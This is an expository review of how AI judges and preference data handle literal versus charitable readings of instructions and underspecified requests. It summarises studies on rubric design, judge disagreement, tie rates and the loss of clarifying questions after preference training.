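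LLMBar can't show whether a judge should read an instruction literally or charitably when the two readings conflict, because Zeng and colleagues changed or removed pairs in which neither answer was objectively better. They define instruction-following as parsing an instruction correctly and adhering to its specified requirements. Some of their instructions came from a Self-Instruct dataset, so no one had sent them, but the experts could still agree on the better answer because an answer to a different question is wrong whatever the requester wanted.

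### A mug in exactly 50 words

Suppose a prompt reads, "Describe our large stoneware mug in exactly 50 words. It has thick walls and a blue glaze that is darker near the handle." Here is answer A.

> This is a large mug. The mug is solid stoneware. It has thick walls. It has a handle. It has a blue glaze. The glaze is darker near the handle. You can drink coffee from it. You can drink tea from it. You can use it at home or work.

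And here is answer B.

> This stoneware mug holds enough coffee for the first hour of the day, and its thick walls keep the last mouthful warm. The blue glaze deepens near the handle, where your thumb rests while you read the news.

Suppose a prompt asks for 50 words. Answer A has 50 words and answer B has 54, and a judge gives A 30 points out of 100 for appeal and B 90. A literal rubric gives 0 to any answer that breaks a stated constraint and gives other answers their points for appeal, so A wins 30 to 0. A charitable rubric treats the 50 words as a guide to length and gives both answers their points for appeal, so B wins 90 to 30.

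Suppose a mixed rubric uses the checklist formula with two items, the word limit (importance $w$) and appeal (importance 100). On the word limit, A scores 100 and B scores 30, the average of 0 from the program and 60 from the judge, which treats B as a near miss.

| Rubric | A, 50 words | B, 54 words | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30 | 0 | A |
| Charitable | 30 | 90 | B |
| Mixed, limit has importance 50 | 53 | 70 | B |
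| Mixed, limit has importance 100 | 65 | 60 | A |

Under the mixed rubric, A wins if $100w + 3000 > 30w + 9000$, which requires an importance $w$ above about 86. The model that wrote the checklist set $w$, and so determined whether A won.

The published rubrics don't settle the matter either. On Cui and colleagues' scale, A deserves a 5 if the intended outcome is a description, but a 3 if it is to make someone want the mug. B could get a 4 or a 3, depending on whether its four extra words count as "minor deviations" or "slight deviations". Ashley and colleagues' rubric has no criterion for appeal, so A could get "great" on all six criteria while B gets "ok" at best. A judge given Driss and colleagues' prompt would probably prefer B.

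The correct verdict depends on why the limit exists. If the shop's website cuts descriptions off after 50 words, B ends with "while you read the" and A is better. If the owner wants all the descriptions in a catalogue to be about the same length, nobody will notice four extra words, and B is far better. If the text has to fit on a printed card, the number of letters matters more than the number of words. But if ChatGPT added the limit to make an older prompt harder, as in Evol-Instruct, there is no underlying reason that could settle which verdict is correct.

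As with Alex's bio, the better answer for real requesters depends on how common each reason is. Let $h$ be the share of people sending this prompt for whom a text over 50 words is useless. A is worth 0.3 to everyone, and B is worth 0.9 to those with a flexible limit and nothing to the rest. B is the better answer on average when

$$0.9(1-h) > 0.3$$

which holds if $h$ is below two thirds. The word "exactly" suggests a high $h$, since a person with a flexible limit could have written "about 50 words". Then again, some people may write "exactly" only because earlier answers ran too long. If nobody sends the prompt, $h$ is undefined, as with the TurpCo report.

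### The case for each reading

A literal rubric gives users a dependable way to set a limit. If a model learns from pairs like B over A that 54 words will do for "exactly 50", the owner of the website with the cutoff has no stronger wording left to use. A literal rubric is also easy to apply, and it is hard to persuade a judge using one to overlook a violation. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier work which found that rewarding bad answers often does more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward good ones. A judge that accepts near misses will reward more bad answers.

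The argument for charitable reading is that people leave out requirements that seem obvious. The mug's owner didn't mention wanting a text that customers would enjoy reading. A rubric limited to the stated words would give full marks to A, and also to worse texts, such as the word "mug" repeated 50 times. The weakness of charitable reading is that the judge decides what was too obvious to mention. With the vitamin D question, GPT-4 decided that a casual user wanted a survey of factors. When a prompt is synthetic, there is no real requester who could object to such a decision.

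A mixed rubric can be strict about what the prompt states and charitable about what it leaves out. This makes sense because a capable model can obey an explicit limit with little loss of quality, but an answer that ignores the limit can be useless to the requester. Without "whole" and "and wake up", B has exactly 50 words and is almost as good. All three rubrics would rank this version above A. Checklists with one added general requirement are close to a mixed rubric. Their results on the five benchmarks support this approach, although those benchmarks don't test whether a model understands why someone set a limit.

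This kind of strictness doesn't help when obeying the limit really does spoil the answer, such as when 50 words are too few for a necessary safety warning. Somebody then has to weigh the limit against the purpose, and the weight in the rubric substitutes for a reason that the prompt doesn't give. Developers could avoid this difficulty by training only on pairs whose ranking is the same under every rubric, such as the shortened B over A. But the model would then see no examples of a limit conflicting with a purpose, and when a real user's request contained such a conflict, it would have to rely on what it learned from the rest of its training.

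## How AI judges handle requests with more than one reading

Even with a rubric for how strictly an answer must follow the prompt, a judge still has to decide what many prompts are asking for. An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that covers antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but mislead someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how much such missing details matter by adding them and comparing the verdicts.

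### Writing in the missing context

Researchers had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five datasets, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. About 76 percent were open-ended, 19 percent depended on opinion and 18 percent lacked essential information, with some queries in more than one group. Only 2 percent were ambiguous in the narrow sense of using a word with two meanings, like "What is a transformer?", so most of the uncertainty came from missing details.

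Three models then judged which queries needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 did. For each of these, the models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For instance, a request for a five-day trip around Switzerland led to questions about the budget, preferred activities and travelling companions. The researchers kept the questions that all three models considered important, about nine per query. GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that the answers described a single consistent situation.

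Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of models under three arrangements. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the added context. In the second, only the judges saw it, and in the third, both did. Five AI judges compared each pair of answers, and three people did the same for 100 queries in each combination of model pair and arrangement. The table gives the average share of judges who sided with the majority, leaving out ties.

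| Models compared | Judges | No context | Judges see context | Judges and models see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| | human | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | AI | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| | human | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | AI | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |
| | human | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

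Agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 points. All the increases among AI judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six among people was. Scores on this measure also run high, since three people choosing at random among two answers and a tie would score about 63 percent. Still, the pattern suggests that judges had disagreed partly because they assumed different things about the user.

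The added context also changed which model won. Without it, AI judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53 to 39 percent. When only the judges had the context, they preferred GPT-4o by 54 to 46, although neither model had received it. The order of Gemma and Jamba also flipped. Human raters' rankings did not flip when only the raters had the context, but when the answering models had it too, people switched to preferring GPT-4o, by 53 to 33 percent.

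No user supplied this context. GPT-4o picked one plausible situation from many, and a different pick might have produced a different winner. Malaviya and colleagues had 251 people check the context for a sample of 154 queries. The reviewers found 76 percent of the follow-up questions important and about 90 percent of the sets of answers realistic, but a realistic situation can still be rare. The experiment shows that verdicts depend on the assumed situation, but it doesn't establish which verdict most people sending the query would endorse.

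The researchers also examined what models assume about the user by default. GPT-4o answered queries without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. The answers appeared to fit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged adults best, and readers with a basic grasp of the topic. The researchers checked Gemini's ratings against human ratings on 25 queries for each of three attributes. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is weak. A judge that assumes the same default user as the answering model would probably not detect the assumption.

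### Decisive verdicts on divided cases

Another way to find requests with several readings is to look for answers on which people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that keep every rater's verdict. Most of the prompts came from real users, but other people judged the answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences.

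Three of the researchers sorted small samples of these pairs by the cause of the disagreement. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Claiming to be unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |
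| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line and waits for input. The user could have wanted either. Disagreements about length and complexity can also come from hidden intent, because a physics student and a curious reader need different explanations of Schrödinger's cat, so intent probably plays a part in a larger share of disagreements than the first row suggests.

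Zhang and colleagues then gave pairs from both datasets to an AI judge that could declare a tie. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

| What the human raters did | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On HelpSteer2, the AI judge's verdicts were somewhat less decisive when people disagreed, but not when they disagreed strongly. On MultiPref, its verdicts were no less decisive when people disagreed.

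When people are evenly split between two answers, an AI judge that consistently picks one hides the split from the model in training. Labels from those people would give a reward gap of zero, but a judge that picks answer A 19 times out of 20 produces the same gap as if 95 percent of people preferred A. With a single label per pair, the training file lists A as chosen, just as it would if everyone preferred A.

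Human labels can lose the same information when developers combine them by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs of answers that strongly divided raters from other pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's label. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each answer scored between 0.58 and 0.65. These models learned from several people's labels for each pair, which a pipeline with a single AI judge doesn't collect.

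The judge also preferred answers that covered several readings of an underspecified request to replies that asked for clarification. On such prompts from CocoNot, a test set of requests that a model should not simply carry out, it gave the first kind an average of 8.5 points out of 10 and clarifying questions 6.9. In another benchmark, WildBench, the researchers found six underspecified prompts to which some model had replied with a question, and the question lost in five. Six cases are weak evidence, but together with the scores they suggest that the example of a judge marking down a question about Alex's bio was realistic.

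### When a model settles an open term

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call this kind of decisiveness "ambiguity collapse". It occurs when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the ways people normally debate and justify such choices. A manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicant may get a confident answer without learning that the model gave productivity more weight than leadership.

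Their taxonomy sorts the risks into three levels. At the process level, people lose chances to think about what a term should mean. At the output level, other readings disappear, and the model's own criteria can pass for neutral ones. At the level of the wider ecosystem, a reading becomes the default as people reuse the output. Preference data is an obvious way for this last risk to arise, since a judge's choice of reading becomes a label that a later model learns from.

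People also settle open terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model does so at a much larger scale, that users tend to treat its answer as final, and that a court or a medical body, unlike a model, has procedures for challenging its interpretation. They accept that a model must often pick one reading to be useful. Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples, so it doesn't measure how often the harms occur. It also excludes terms that have one clearly correct meaning in context.

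Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that more detailed rubrics solve only part of the problem. A definition of "harmful" can settle whether emotional harm counts, but not how much of it is too much. They also discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied written principles from Anthropic. The judges disagreed about what would benefit humanity in 85 percent of scenarios. The experimenters proposed making the rules or their application more uniform. Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpret the split as reasonable moral disagreement, which uniform verdicts would only hide. By the same logic, the higher agreement in *Contextualized Evaluations* is an improvement only if the added context resembles what real users would have supplied.

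### Do more capable models judge better?

A stronger model might infer more from a prompt. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) studied a related skill, pragmatics, or what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. They compared how well 14 models judged pragmatically appropriate language with how well the models produced it. For example, someone who asks "How old is the current king of France?" assumes France has a king, and a good reply corrects that assumption. A model can recognise such a reply as good even if it fails to write one itself.

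Many models were better at judging answers than at writing them. The gap was large for the three models tested on false assumptions like the one about the king. On one of the two datasets, Llama 8B corrected the assumption in 16 percent of its own answers but classified 44 percent of answers correctly. Part of this gap comes from the format, because judges chose among three labels and random guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time. Mistral 7B scored 33 percent as a judge and corrected the assumption in 2 percent of its own answers.

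The newest models in the study partly reversed the pattern. One task was to choose between words such as "a" and "the" when the context makes only one appropriate, as in "the sun". GPT-4o judged 92 percent of these sentences correctly but produced only 67 percent correctly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all of them correctly but judged only 86 and 82 percent correctly, respectively. On a third task, logical deduction, GPT-5 made no errors in either role. Greater ability evidently helps, but a developer can't infer how well a model judges from how well it writes.

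Each of these items has a correct answer, unlike the request "Write a short bio for Alex." The study therefore tests whether a judge can detect what a text implies, which it must do to interpret requests, but not whether it can detect that a request has several readings. The study also predates stronger models.

### An option to declare a tie

Developers can let a judge declare a tie when a request has more than one reading, but recent judges rarely do so when they compare two chatbot answers. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared ties on only 4.25 percent of single-turn queries, including those where both answers were poor. It picked the opposite answer to the human voter 1,102 times. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, asked to choose A, B or a tie on 7,000 pairs, almost always picked a side. How often a judge declares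 a tie depends heavily on how developers ask. In the same study, scoring each answer separately produced identical scores for 67 percent of pairs, largely because the judge used only about 20 different values.

Judges of search results behave differently. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models declared ties in about 24 to 45 percent of pairs, and more often when the two documents were closer in relevance. One document in each of these pairs was more relevant, so the models that declared ties had failed to detect the difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers have the same content, but as a loss of information when one answer is moderately better.

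Human ties are more informative. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that they cluster in comparisons between closely matched models, where the median tie rate is 21 percent. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, AI judges declared ties in 6 to 8 percent of comparisons without the context and in less than 1 percent with it. The human tie rate rose for all three pairs of models when the answering models also saw the context. The researchers suggest that people saw little difference between two answers that both fitted the user, while AI judges checked the listed details one by one and magnified small differences.

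Even a well-placed tie can't show that the better response depends on who is asking. A professional bio and a dating profile for Alex are each clearly better for some people and equally good for no one, so a tie would train the model to treat the difference as unimportant.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable, so that a rater can choose both "yes" and "no" to show that a case is open. They prove that when raters must pick one, it is impossible to tell from their choices alone how many would have accepted both.

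This can affect which judge a developer selects. In a test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with human raters when they had to choose a single answer. Guerdan and colleagues then assumed that 30 percent of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Under that assumption, Claude made the same decision as the human population on 55 percent of comments, compared with 84 percent for the best judge. Claude was still the best judge if the share was 20 percent or less. Nobody had asked the raters whether they would also accept "toxic", so the true share is unknown.

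### Asking the judge for the readings

A developer could tell the judge to list the possible readings of a request before it scores anything. The closest evidence comes from models acting as assistants. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often identify an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but when they just have to answer it, they overwhelmingly do so without asking for clarification. If judges are similar, an explicit instruction could get them to use knowledge they otherwise wouldn't.

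An AI judge also does well when it doesn't have to detect the ambiguity itself. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge labeled how each response handled a question known to be ambiguous, for example by choosing a specific interpretation. Its labels matched a human annotator's on every response in a small sample. But classifying how a response handles ambiguity is easier than deciding which response is best.

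Even a judge that is given the intended reading may accept an answer to a different one. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a question that reads, in full, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and that, according to the dataset, asks who played the girl in the 2003 film. A model answered a more obvious reading, saying that the boy and girl have no names. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked this correct even though it had the reference answer. This was the only error among 30 verdicts that the researchers checked by hand, and they found it hard to fault the model's reply. The person who asked the question could have noticed the misunderstanding and followed up.

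None of these three studies has a judge list the readings, score both answers under each and combine the results. That procedure would address the tendency to settle on one reading, but the judge would still have to supply the weights $q(g \mid x)$, because how common each reading is can't be determined from the list alone.

### Human raters also guess

Contractors who judge other people's requests have to guess too, so it may seem unfair to hold guessing against AI judges. The difference lies in what happens to wrong guesses across a whole dataset. Consider a kind of request that real people send, and let a rater's error be the gap between the weight they give to one reading and the share of senders who mean it. This error has three parts. One is common to all raters, one is the rater's own leaning, and one is a slip on a particular prompt. If $J$ independent raters each label $N$ such prompts,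 the common part remains in full, and the other two leave an average error with variance

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{JN}$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the raters' leanings and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of their slips. With many raters, both terms shrink. With one judge, $J$ is 1, and labelling a million more prompts reduces only the second term. The judge's own leaning stays at full size and points the same way in every label.

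A single judge can give the same response different ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most common score. Averaging repeated ratings removes this variation but not the judge's bias.

Using several models as judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences, for example by whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from their majority. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

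$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 on the main dataset, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of items, compared with 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. The effective number of judges fell to 1.9 when the models reasoned step by step, and was 2.0 on a test in which they compared pairs of answers.

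Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favours people because their own majority defines the right answer, so errors that most of them share aren't counted. The tasks were also simpler than judging an open-ended request. Still, models from different companies made many of the same mistakes, which fits the distinction between leanings that cancel out and leanings that don't.

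Human raters can also share a bias, like the labellers who misread some web searches. But a developer who keeps every human rater's verdict can at least see where they disagree, which isn't possible when a single AI judge repeats the same guess.

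## What models learn about interpretation from this data

Training on invented requests can teach a model several things about interpretation, some of which depend more than others on having a real requester. For example, a model trained on "Make this email better" can learn the form of a good answer, which is a revised email rather than an essay about emails. It can learn the most common reading of the request, which may be to make a work email clearer and more polite. It can also learn what to do when unsure, for instance when nothing shows whether the sender wants to sound firm or friendly.

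### The form of a good answer

Self-Instruct is good evidence that models can learn the form of an answer from tasks that no real person requested. Training GPT-3 on tasks it had generated itself raised its score on unseen benchmark tasks by 33 points, to 39.9. When Wang and colleagues instead trained it on a similar number of examples from existing research datasets, it scored 37.9.

The benchmark consisted mostly of classification tasks, so the team also wrote 252 instructions for things people might use a model for, such as emails, social media and programming. The people who wrote the instructions also rated the answers, so they knew what each request meant, even though they had invented it for a test. When answers with minor flaws counted as acceptable, the model trained on its own data came within 5 points of an early InstructGPT model, which was trained on data from OpenAI's customers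 and human labels.

GPT-3 needed little of this data, probably because it had already learned most of the skills from web text. The gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions on the benchmark and after about 16,000 on the 252 practical instructions. Training on better answers to the same invented tasks, written by a newer InstructGPT model, improved the results by another 10 percent.

Wang and colleagues warn that the gains may be concentrated in tasks common in GPT-3's original training text, and that the model may handle unusual instructions badly. They did not test ordinary instructions given for an unusual purpose.

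### The commonest reading

To learn the most common reading of a prompt, a model needs information about what people who send that prompt want. Some of this information comes from its pretraining text, and an AI judge's guesses add more. Researchers can test whether data from real people adds anything further by training one model with that data and one without it.

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, compared real prompts with Magpie's synthetic ones. They had Llama-3.1-405B answer the opening messages of real chatbot conversations. The same model had written both the prompts and the answers in one of the Magpie datasets. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on 49,052 examples of each kind and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1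 to 10. It scored 6.20 with the human prompts and 5.61 with the synthetic ones. In a second comparison, with 200,000 examples and answers from Gemma 2, the scores were 6.50 with human prompts and 5.82 with synthetic ones.

Real prompts seem to be better training material. However, one of the four base models in the study, OLMo 2, did better overall with a Magpie dataset, although that dataset contained longer conversations. The quality of the answers also mattered more than the origin of the prompts. Trained on real prompts, Llama scored 6.82 with the new answers but at most 4.15 with the answers chatbots had originally given in 2023. The training data included no reactions from the people who wrote the prompts, so the gain from real prompts could come from their range of topics rather than from better knowledge of what people mean.

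Users' reactions are more direct evidence of intent. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that about 27 percent of user messages in WildChat refine an earlier request or comment on the answer. They had a Llama model revise its answers in response to these messages, then trained it with DPO to prefer the revised answer to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy on answers that the model had rewritten without seeing the user's follow-up message.

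| Training data | Judged as the user would | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| rewrites without the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| rewrites that respond to the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% |

For the middle column, OpenAI's o3 read a user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer the trained model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. Feedback from requesters added almost 6 points on this measure but almost nothing on AlpacaEval. A benchmark that doesn't account for who is asking can apparently miss most of the benefit of requesters' feedback.

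The model that rewrote without the user's message also couldn't see its own earlier answer, which may account for some of the difference. Jin and colleagues also ran a small human study, but it compared the trained models only with the untrained one. The feedback was noisy, and without filtering it improved the untrained model's score by only 2.5 points. The filter relied on reward models, so an automatic judge still decided which users' feedback was used.

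Training on real conversations doesn't always work better than training on synthetic ones. In *PersonaForge* (2026), a model plays a user who gradually reveals what they want. The paper reports that Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.3 percent after training on these synthetic conversations, 75.6 percent after training on the same amount of logged conversations with real users, and 76.2 percent with neither. A likely reason is that the logged user's messages are fixed and can't respond to what the model now writes. However, the test favoured the synthetic data because it also used a model as the user and another as the judge. The synthetic conversations also started from real people's queries, so the requests were not entirely synthetic.

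### Grounding acts before and after preference training

The most direct study of what preference data teaches a model to do when unsure is by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They look at grounding acts, the things speakers do to make sure they understand each other, and count three of them:

- Clarifying checks what the other person meant, as in "Did you mean your sister?"
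- Following up asks for more about something already understood, as in "Are you happy about the new job?"
- Acknowledging signals understanding and does nothing else, as in "I see."

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three datasets, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. At each point where the supporter, teacher or fundraiser spoke, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the model's messages and the human ones. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely to contain a grounding act than the human messages.

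To find out which stage of training was responsible, they trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback. They saved ten checkpoints of the model during each stage and tested them all on the emotional support conversations. They used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model used an act at the same points as the human supporter.

Agreement showed no trend during instruction tuning but fell during DPO. The correlation between DPO training steps and agreement was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifications, with an average of −0.79. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfectly straight decline.

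| | Humans | Mistral before DPO | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that follow up | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Messages that acknowledge | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Messages that clarify | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Agreement on follow-ups | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Agreement on acknowledgments | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Agreement on clarifications | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The agreement figures for humans come from a separate test, in which pairs of counsellors independently wrote the next message for 50 conversations.

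Shaikh and colleagues' figures show a reduction only in follow-ups, although they summarise their result as a reduction in grounding acts. After DPO, the model acknowledged more often and asked clarifying questions about twice as often, but its timing matched people's less well, so it hadn't learned when it is unsure.

The figures for clarification are also uncertain. The supporters in these conversations wrote at most about 1,100 messages, so the model clarified no more than about 5 times before DPO and 10 times after it. For all three acts, the margins of error before and after DPO overlap, so the main evidence is the steady decline across checkpoints, which all come from one training run. The researchers also started DPO from the instruction-tuned checkpoint with the highest agreement. When a checkpoint is chosen for its high score, that score is usually a little inflated by luck, so we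 should expect some decline. But that luck doesn't explain why agreement kept falling at later checkpoints.

The team looked for a cause in the data and found questions in 13.77 percent of UltraFeedback's chosen answers and 18.35 percent of the rejected ones. They also report 18.35 percent for the whole dataset. If both figures count single answers, this can't be right, since the average of the two groups is about 16 percent. The difference between chosen and rejected answers is probably sound, because the statistic they report for it matches what about 62,000 pairs would give, which is close to one pair per prompt.

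We can estimate how strongly this difference would discourage questions by assuming that they occur independently in the two answers to a prompt. When only one answer contains a question, GPT-4 would then reject that answer about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if questions made no difference. The share would be higher if two answers to the same prompt tend to be alike in whether they contain a question. But the count includes every kind of question, such as a closing offer of further help, and GPT-4 may have rejected some of these answers for unrelated faults. The count therefore doesn't show how GPT-4 treated clarifying questions that the request called for.

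### Synthetic labels or one-turn judging?

The decline seems to have a broader cause than the missing requesters in UltraFeedback. That dataset has an AI judge and many synthetic prompts, but about a third of its prompts came from real ChatGPT users. In a second experiment in the same study, Shaikh and colleagues tested Archangel, a set of models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. The preference data for these models included Anthropic's conversations, in which crowdworkers judged the replies to their own requests.

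| Llama 7B from the Archangel set | Instruction tuning only | With DPO | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that clarify | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Agreement on follow-ups | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Agreement on acknowledgments | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Agreement on clarifications | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Agreement also fell here, and by a larger proportion than in the Mistral experiment, though the two experiments used different models and training procedures. The model again sometimes clarified more often while agreeing less with people about when to clarify. Using real judges, some of whom had made the requests themselves, evidently doesn't prevent the problem.

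A rival explanation is that raters and AI judges score one reply at a time and never see the better answer that a clarifying question can lead to. Someone who wants a bio for Alex may prefer a mediocre draft to a question when comparing the two, even if the question would lead to a better bio. Shaikh and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that people who judge single replies tend to agree on qualities such as accuracy and relevance, so replies that respond to the prompt immediately get better labels.

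*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) offers some support for both explanations, since longer conversations and information from real users both seem to help. It describes models that learn from simulated conversations in which users clarify their requests and change their minds. The models did worse in conversations of several turns when the researchers presented each training task in a single turn. They also adapted less well to different users when the simulated users followed a fixed description of user behaviour instead of one learned from real people's histories.

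To separate the two causes, researchers would need to keep the prompts and replies the same and vary only who judges them and when. Requesters could judge some replies immediately and others after seeing where the conversation led, and an AI judge could do the same. If requesters who judge immediately also reject useful questions, then finding real requesters for every prompt wouldn't be enough.

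### Current models and underspecified requests

How often a model asks for clarification depends heavily on what the request leaves out. Su and Cardie used 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role in several films. The ten models they tested, the newest from the GPT-4.1 generation, usually answered directly more than 95 percent of the time. Even the models most inclined to ask did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, many of the models correctly identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, but they also mislabelled many clear ones, so they recognise ambiguity less well than these figures suggest. Su and Cardie blame training rewards for the lack of clarifying questions, though they didn't vary the training to test this.

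In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7 percent of prompts from which researchers had removed the thing the question was about. The rates for individual models ranged from 31.7 to 35.9 percent. When a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question, guessing at the incomplete one led to more errors. Only the answer to the complete version was correct in 97 cases, and only the answer to the incomplete version was correct in 20.

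The studies used different models, but the contrast would make sense if models mostly ask when something is visibly missing and guess when the words have a usual reading. Labels that reward the most common reading would encourage this habit. A request like "Write a short bio for Alex" looks complete, so models would tend to guess.

In real use, these guesses seem to fail often. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to label conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns and gave more than the user had asked for in 45 percent. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns. In a comparison dataset, people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2 percent of turns, but they gave more than was asked for in 5 percent, and users made corrections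 in 3 percent. The tasks differed, so the two datasets aren't directly comparable. Still, an assistant that understands people well enough evidently doesn't need to ask for clarification often.

Some newer models ask too many questions. *LHAW* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks with missing details. Its AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent of such trials. Developers can therefore make models ask more or less often, but getting them to ask at the right time is harder.

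Telling a model to ask questions doesn't fix the timing either. When Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify where necessary, it did so in 1.2 percent of messages, up from none, but its agreement with people about when to clarify was slightly worse than chance. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Reasoning may help a little. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) counted 276 questions from an older Llama model, up to 327 when the prompt encouraged it to reason, and 354 from a small DeepSeek reasoning model, though these totals include questions regardless of relevance.

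A model can also respond to uncertainty by answering several readings of a request at once, but only if it can identify those readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that more capable models recognise more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. A model with no information about the second *Jungle Book* film can't clarify which of the two a person means.

The strongest models can often recognize an ambiguity that they don't mention. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on database questions. One question asked for the average rental price per day of a group of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six, averaging their daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. All four models averaged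 the daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and only Sonnet also gave the result of the other method.

The full test had 204 such questions, each with two more specific versions that settled which reading was meant. The prompt told the models to state their assumptions and answer any other readings too. But when a model could calculate both readings, it gave both only 15 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model. When it left one out, it could calculate that reading in 72 to 94 percent of cases if asked directly. When the wording settled the reading, the models almost never raised another.

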